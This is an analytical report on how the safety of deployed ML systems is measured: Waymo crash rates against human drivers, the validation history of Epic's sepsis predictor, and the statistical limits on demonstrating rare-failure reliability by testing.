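Since 2021 the road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a self-driving car's crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is hit, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the self-driving car struck something.

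NHTSA describes its crash reporting as an early warning of defects and did not design it for comparing crash rates. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. The agency also decided against collecting reports of near misses because of the extra burden. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything has not crashed, so the Austin violations would not appear in these records.

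Without mileage, the counts can mislead. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. The TruDi reports could in principle reflect the same pattern. Researchers can't check crash rates per mile for most robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. That method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

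### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human, up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), one of Waymo's own safety publications, takes its human baseline from police-reported crashes and official mileage for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, a serious injury and an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was at intersections, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction for all injury crashes was 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

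The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, then did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 crash records from several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that were not really crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control left 736. Many of these were tiny bumps that a human driver would never report, so counting them would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

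Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though this was based on just two crashes.

Waymo also publishes running totals, which had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

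| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the analysis | Waymo | IIHS | Waymo |
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Data up to | January 2025 | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Allowance for human crashes that nobody reported | Raises the human injury rate | None; leaves out robotaxi crashes too minor to report | Raises the human injury rate |
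| Injury crashes compared with human drivers | 79% fewer | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for little of the result. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without that adjustment, its latest figure of 82% would fall to about 74%.

However, the agreement between the three analyses is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. All three rely on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that Waymo published, and their periods overlap. The IIHS researchers' judgment was independent, but they still used Waymo's data. Hiding serious crashes would be a considerable risk for Waymo, because NHTSA can investigate and the other driver, the police or a passenger may well report them. Missing reports therefore seem unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

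In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS analysis, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but accept that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit as long as robotaxis don't add much traffic. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by a similar amount. This is a fairly good answer, although it doesn't address the added traffic.

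### What is still too rare to compare

The IIHS analysis found no deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, Waymo cars would still have had about a one-in-three chance of driving those 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six, which is still few enough for one or two crashes to change the comparison. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths separately.

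Crash data for cyclists and pedestrians show how quickly estimates can become more certain as mileage grows. The IIHS sample had only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist result was compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to more than three times as many. Waymo's much larger totals included 9 injury crashes with cyclists and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 65 and 93 expected from the human baseline.

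Waymo's safety on freeways is still unresolved, because it has driven too few miles on them for the comparison to include them. The findings also can't be applied to other companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without its mileage nobody outside the company can say whether that is a lot. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

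Averages over several years can also hide a bad software release. Most of Waymo's published research pools all its driverless miles, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. A release that doubled one uncommon type of crash for two months would barely change the total.

### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued that more people will die if self-driving cars that are already safer than the average driver are held back until they are nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled deaths over several decades under many assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in most of the short-term scenarios. In the long run,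 waiting never did clearly better, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Waymo uses the RAND result to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, similarly complained that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

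Waymo's figures now give some support to the argument that delaying deployment can also cause harm. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. If people had otherwise driven the same distance, keeping the cars off the road would have led to many of those injuries. People would not have driven quite as far, because robotaxis also drive around empty. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that robotaxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than cars driving for Uber and Lyft.

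The argument depends on a measured benefit, which the public reports on TruDi can't provide. It also concerns how good a system has to be before release, not when measurement should begin. Testing a pedestrian detector from the first month of a project need not delay the car's release, and may well allow an earlier one. The RAND model's early-release policy assumes that someone already knows the car is 10% safer. Crash rates can't show this before release, and test driving alone would take an enormous number of miles to do so.

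A low average crash rate also doesn't excuse a fault that the developer knows about and can fix. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a driverless service "safe", partly because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog adds that the comparison counts only collisions, not cases where cars pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, with no exemption for vehicles that are safer than most. NHTSA points out that this duty applies whatever the crash-reporting order requires.

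The reply seems right to me in the usual case, because the two sides are comparing different things.

 

Kalra and Groves compared robotaxis with human drivers, but once a developer has found a fault, the choice is between robotaxis with the fault and the same robotaxis without it. Waymo sent out its first school-bus correction in November 2025 while its fleet kept running, so it did not have to give up any of the fleet's safety benefit to make the correction.

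Deciding whether to stop the service is harder when a repair takes months and stopping is the only sure protection. Stopping then makes sense if the fault would probably do more harm in those months than the cars would prevent. A less drastic option is often available, such as keeping the cars away from streets near schools while buses are loading.

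## One hospital model validated repeatedly: the Epic sepsis predictor

Recalls and crash counts rarely show how well a learned model itself performed. The evidence is much better for Epic's sepsis predictor, because researchers have compared its scores with the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of hospital patients, first for the original version and then for its replacement.

### Version 1 in hospitals

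Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model calculated a score from 0 to 100 from the vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other entries in a patient's record. If the score reached the hospital's chosen threshold, staff received an alert. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. Epic set the weights using data from three health systems.

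University of Colorado Health, a hospital group, licensed the model in 2017 and had tested it before 2018. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the group's existing warning score over 8,206 hospital stays. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The new model did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. However, it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues noted that the model did not run in emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay. Still, these results, published by early 2019, suggested that the alert might come after doctors already suspected sepsis.

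A larger external validation followed in June 2021. External validation tests a model on patients from outside the places that supplied its development data. University of Michigan researchers checked the scores from 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

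Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model flagged 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Clinicians had already given antibiotics promptly in most of the 843 sepsis stays. Antibiotics were late in only 183, or about one in every 38 of all the stays flagged.

### Why version 1 did poorly

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's results and theirs. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

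The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which later research pointed to as a third problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1 pm. An ordinary validation would count this as 45 minutes' warning from the model, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

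Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's performance depended on its later scores. They calculated performance three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of those scores. The strictest test kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

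| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the stricter test, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied on what clinicians were doing.

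Antibiotics were probably not the only source of leakage. Among the individual orders, performance dropped most when the researchers discarded all scores after a blood culture order, so removing antibiotics from the inputs might leave much of the problem in place. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that the team suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

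Performance also depended on the mix of patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reported on a study of nine hospitals, which found that version 1 performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer, or more patients with several conditions.

Epic had measured its model before hospitals relied on it, and the results looked good, but its measurement gave the model credit for agreeing with clinicians after they had acted. Discovering this did not require exposing patients to the alerts. Kamran and colleagues needed only the model's scores and the times of orders, both of which a developer can get by running a model on old records.

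### What version 2 changed

Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The Michigan study came out four months after development began, so its publication can't have prompted the redesign, though the criticism may have influenced later work. Epic said only that it had made the upgrade to improve the software.

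The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also adjust this version to their own past patients (fine-tuning), which they could not do with the original.

Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with the international Sepsis-3 definition, which it said did not exist when it built the first model. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if a measure of organ failure worsens by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, researchers identify a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so the new definition still depends partly on what clinicians do and leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

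It is less clear how far Epic dealt with the leakage through the inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medication among the inputs of version 2. Epic shares the full development details with its customers, so outsiders can't easily check whether the inputs still include antibiotics.

The best comparison of the two versions is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems that had fine-tuned version 2 before switching to it. Version 1 kept running in the background with its scores hidden from staff, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 2 was better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for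 version 1.

Comparing the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading. The earlier study covered patients admitted to hospital, while many in the new one went home from the emergency department within hours, and a model can often classify such patients correctly as low-risk. Dutta and colleagues found this effect in their own data from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, where version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department.

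Wong and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC barely fell, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which is good evidence that version 2 depends much less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off the scores at antibiotic or culture orders, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they did so at the first lactate order. The dependence may therefore be reduced but not eliminated.

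The sites still differed a lot, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare them, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
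| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital therefore can't copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would have received fewer alarms, but the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases.

Even the 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases there.

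The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three common definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Sepsis models in general show variation on this scale. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.91, but estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere between 0.66 and 0.98.

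### Why most alarms are still false

Version 2 is a clear improvement, but only about 13% of its alarms at Michigan were correct, because so few patients there had sepsis. At Michigan's rate of 4.1%, 410 of every 10,000 encounters involve sepsis and 9,590 do not. With 60% sensitivity, the model flags 246 of the 410. With 83% specificity, it also flags 17% of the 9,590, or about 1,630. So 246 of its 1,876 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 13%.

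The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × incidence) / [(sensitivity × incidence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC of the four in the table, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. At Oregon's incidence, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would have made about half of its alarms right.

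For half of Michigan's alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4%, which would cut false alarms from 1,630 to 246. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but the model then misses more patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

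Whether 13% is good enough depends on how staff respond to an alarm. If a nurse spends a few minutes at the bedside, checking about eight patients to find one with sepsis may be reasonable. If staff give antibiotics straight away, seven of those eight patients are treated for a condition they won't develop. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks or team discussions to sort true alarms from false ones.

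### Scoring each stay or each prediction

Another weakness of the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 is that they are calculated from one score per encounter. A patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of predictions, and staff have to respond to alarms as they come.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scoring method matters. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where version 2 of the predictor was running in silent mode, on live patients but with its scores hidden from staff so that they couldn't affect treatment. The AUROC was 0.86 when they scored each stay once and 0.62 when they scored every hourly prediction.

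For the first figure, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score in the whole stay. This is biased in several ways:

- It uses knowledge that a nurse does not have. Nobody on the ward knows which eight hours will turn out to be the ones before sepsis.
- It ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay if the patient later develops sepsis.
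- Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

For example, a patient might trigger alarms 30 hours, 20 hours and 4 hours before sepsis begins. These count as one success if the whole stay is scored, but if each alarm is scored on whether sepsis begins within the next eight hours, the first two are false and only the last is correct, which is closer to what the staff experienced. At an alert threshold of 25, the positive predictive value at Tufts was 14.5% when scored by stay and about 4% when scored by prediction, or about 24 false alarms for every correct one.

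The second method has problems of its own, because its results depend on how far ahead the researchers choose to look. An alarm nine hours before sepsis counts as false if the limit is eight hours, though a doctor might be glad of it. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 4 hours. With the same model and the same alerts, the number was 35 for sepsis within 12 hours and 8 for sepsis at any later point in the stay.

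Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can prevent a more useful alarm from sounding afterwards. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting to reduce the burden of alerts, although they found that it did not make the remaining alerts accurate. The 0.53 figure may overstate the harm, since a nurse who responded to the first alarm may still be watching the patient when the second would have sounded. But if a hospital validates the model without muting and then mutes alerts once the model is deployed, the validation does not measure how the model will perform in use.

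Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions. Their AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 hours and 0.75 to 0.85 within 12 hours, much higher than the 0.62 at Tufts. One likely reason is that their four sites had fine-tuned the model for local patients, while Tufts used the standard version.

The studies also calculated the AUROC differently. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared patients only with others at the same stage of their stay. Wong and colleagues pooled predictions from all stages. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model's scores were also highest soon after arrival. If the other sites had a similar pattern, pooling would raise the AUROC, because ranking a new arrival above a patient on their fifth day would count in the model's favour. That ranking would reflect a real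 difference in risk, but one that staff could already infer from when each patient arrived.

No study has separated these two explanations. Running the standard and fine-tuned versions on the same patients and calculating the AUROC both ways could do so. Dutta and colleagues, who also used a locally trained model, found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, which is consistent with either explanation.

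### A better version, but a slow replacement

Harris Health, which runs public hospitals in Houston, switched on version 1 in December 2022. By then the Michigan results had been public for 18 months and version 2 had been available for about four months. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits there in 2023. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

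In August 2025, three years after version 2 was released, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Waymo updated its entire fleet within two weeks once its school-bus correction was ready, but Epic's customers each have to decide to switch. Those that want a locally tuned model must also prepare their own data and choose a new threshold.

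The sequence supports the claim that measurement can guide redesign. Outside researchers identified the flawed definition and the leakage, Epic changed the definition, and the new model did better on the same patients, including on predictions made before clinicians had acted. It is uncertain how much of this came from the outside criticism, because Epic had started work before the main study appeared. The measurement also came late, since hundreds of hospitals were using version 1 before researchers had established how it performed.

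### Whether patients benefited

None of these validations counted patients harmed by version 1. A missed case does not harm a patient if clinicians recognise the sepsis anyway, as they often did at Michigan. False alarms may have led to unnecessary antibiotics or taken staff away from sicker patients, but nobody measured how often either happened.

The evidence of benefit is mixed. MetroHealth reported a randomised trial in which emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients receiving usual care. The trial took place before version 2 was released, so it shows that even the older model could help in the right setting. The warnings also went to pharmacists, which may have contributed to the result. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that version 1 did not speed up antibiotics.

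A third study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias, because the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. If staff start looking harder for sepsis, they find milder cases, and the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if no lives are saved.

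Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study of version 2 to measure effects on deaths or other outcomes. A higher AUROC does not guarantee better outcomes, because staff can respond to only so many alarms. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic sepsis scores from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and found that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC when the hospital's capacity to respond is limited. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more alarms than a ward could answer. A hospital with enough nurses for ten extra checks per shift needs to know how many of those ten patients will have sepsis and whether the checks will lead to earlier treatment.

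## Statistical theory: what testing can show about rare failures

The studies of Epic's model included thousands of sepsis cases, but engineers who test brakes or flight controls have very few failures to count, because the ones that matter most should almost never happen. Engineers can use statistical theory to calculate how long a test must run to show that such a failure is rare enough, but for the strictest targets the test would take too long for anyone to finish.

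### Where the targets come from

To set aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, regulators started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, so regulators allowed all the systems together one per ten million hours. They then assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has a round figure of about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

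In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated what the limit in a US Federal Aviation Administration circular means for a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a given failure condition has about a 10% chance of ever occurring. They did not think the limit too strict, because an aircraft has many critical systems. Other targets vary widely. One processor for urban trains had to fail less than once per trillion hours, while British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

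Regulators do not apply the aviation target to software errors, which is a large exception. Those who drafted the aviation software standard looked for a way to set numerical limits on such errors, but concluded that the available methods did not give results they could trust, so the standard prescribes good engineering practice instead. By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

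Many ML components do not need a failure rate nearly as low as one per billion hours. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that the confidence required should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because a person is less likely to notice a problem and step in when a system is more automated. By that standard, a sepsis alert that a nurse checks can be much less reliable than a detector that controls the brakes.

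### How long a clean test has to run

Suppose that a system has the same small probability p of failing in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean test is convincing if a system that only just missed the target would rarely pass it. For 95% confidence, such a system should pass no more than 5% of the time:

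e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

To demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test must run for 3 billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 342,000 years to do this, and 1,000 aircraft would take about 342 years. A single failure during the test raises the required time from 3/p to about 4.7/p hours, where p is the hourly failure rate to be demonstrated.

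The probability that a system meets the target depends on both its test result and how good it was likely to be before testing. A pass therefore does not by itself mean that this probability is 95%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, this would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer, as the mileages in this table show:

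| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

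The second row is based on how counts vary by chance. To know a rate to within 20%, researchers need about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events, and human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles for 96 deaths to occur. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the smallest figure for deaths. But the company needed years of public service to reach that total and changed the software along the way, so the total is no guide to what a test before release could achieve.

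Two critics think these mileage estimates are too high. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. This is a sensible first test, but it assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. A car could have few crashes and still have a rare fault that kills pedestrians, who aren't protected by seat belts or airbags.

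Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated that only millions of miles are needed in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes. Young objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had based their estimates of billions of miles on a bell curve. This objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which does not depend on a bell curve. Much of the remaining gap may arise because Young tested for "Vision Zero", the elimination of fatal crashes. A fleet with no fatal crashes can be distinguished from human drivers in fewer miles than one that is 20% safer.

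### Ways around the test, and why they fail

Extrapolating from early results can still leave a test impractically long. In this method, developers test a program, fix each fault they find and plot how fast the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied it to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault.

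Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out by testing except to run the changed program for a long time. This is a bigger problem for ML components, because retraining a model to recognise one kind of pedestrian can change its behaviour on other kinds.

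They also calculated that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is just 50%. To have even 50% confidence in a billion hours of safe operation, the observer must already have seen a billion.

Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two versions are wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours, although nobody had to test any version for that long.

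Butler and Finelli object that the result depends entirely on the versions failing independently. If they don't, the same three versions could fail together as often as once in about 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions can fail together even if the teams never copy each other's mistakes, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Neural networks are at least as vulnerable to this, since a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is a hard case for most cameras and most training sets.

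Testing whether versions fail independently leads back to the original problem, because joint failures are also rare. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

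Faster testing can help in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day could be tested to the strict target in 1.3 years if each trial took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is much less to gain from speeding up its tests. Simulation now lets developers run many copies of a system at once, but somebody still has to know the right answer for each trial, and the simulated world has to resemble the real one. Even a billion simulated crossings provide little evidence about a kind of crossing that the simulator's designers never thought of. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, therefore ask developers to justify their confidence in the simulator as well.

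These limits on testing do not rule out highly reliable software. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers who built such a system would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/p bound leaves out everything engineers learned before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and updating it as test results come in. But specifying a full prior requires far more detailed knowledge than anyone has. An engineer may be fairly sure that a failure rate is low but unable to say how likely each value is.

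Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it, engineers state how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. They also give a lower limit on the failure rate, which no real vehicle could go below because, for example, parts break. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the least favourable one.

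Suppose the engineers want to show that a rate is below p, and already have confidence θ that it is no higher than a better value, g. After a clean test, the least favourable prior is the one that puts all their belief exactly at g and all their doubt just above p. Their confidence after n clean miles is then:

θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 95% gives the length of the test:

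n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − g)

The table applies this formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It assumes that the engineers' earlier evidence suggests a rate no higher than a tenth of that.

| Confidence before the test | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With 90% confidence beforehand, the engineers need little more than a quarter of the 275 million miles. With 50%, they need slightly more than the ordinary bound, because the method uses the worst case for anything their prior beliefs leave unspecified. In the last row, they already have 95% confidence, so they need no test miles. The saving comes entirely from the earlier evidence, so that evidence has to be as good as the miles it replaces.

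Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a related result in which n failure-free hours can support confidence in about 10n more. If engineers are 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, then after n failure-free hours even the least favourable prior gives at least a 93% chance of surviving the next 10n hours. Someone with no prior knowledge would put that chance at 9%. A company could start with a small fleet and expand it in steps, with each failure-free period supporting confidence in a longer one. But the 90% belief alone already guaranteed at least a 90% chance of survival, so the failure-free hours raised that minimum by only three percentage points. If the belief was wrong, the first passengers and pedestrians would be exposed to the fault.

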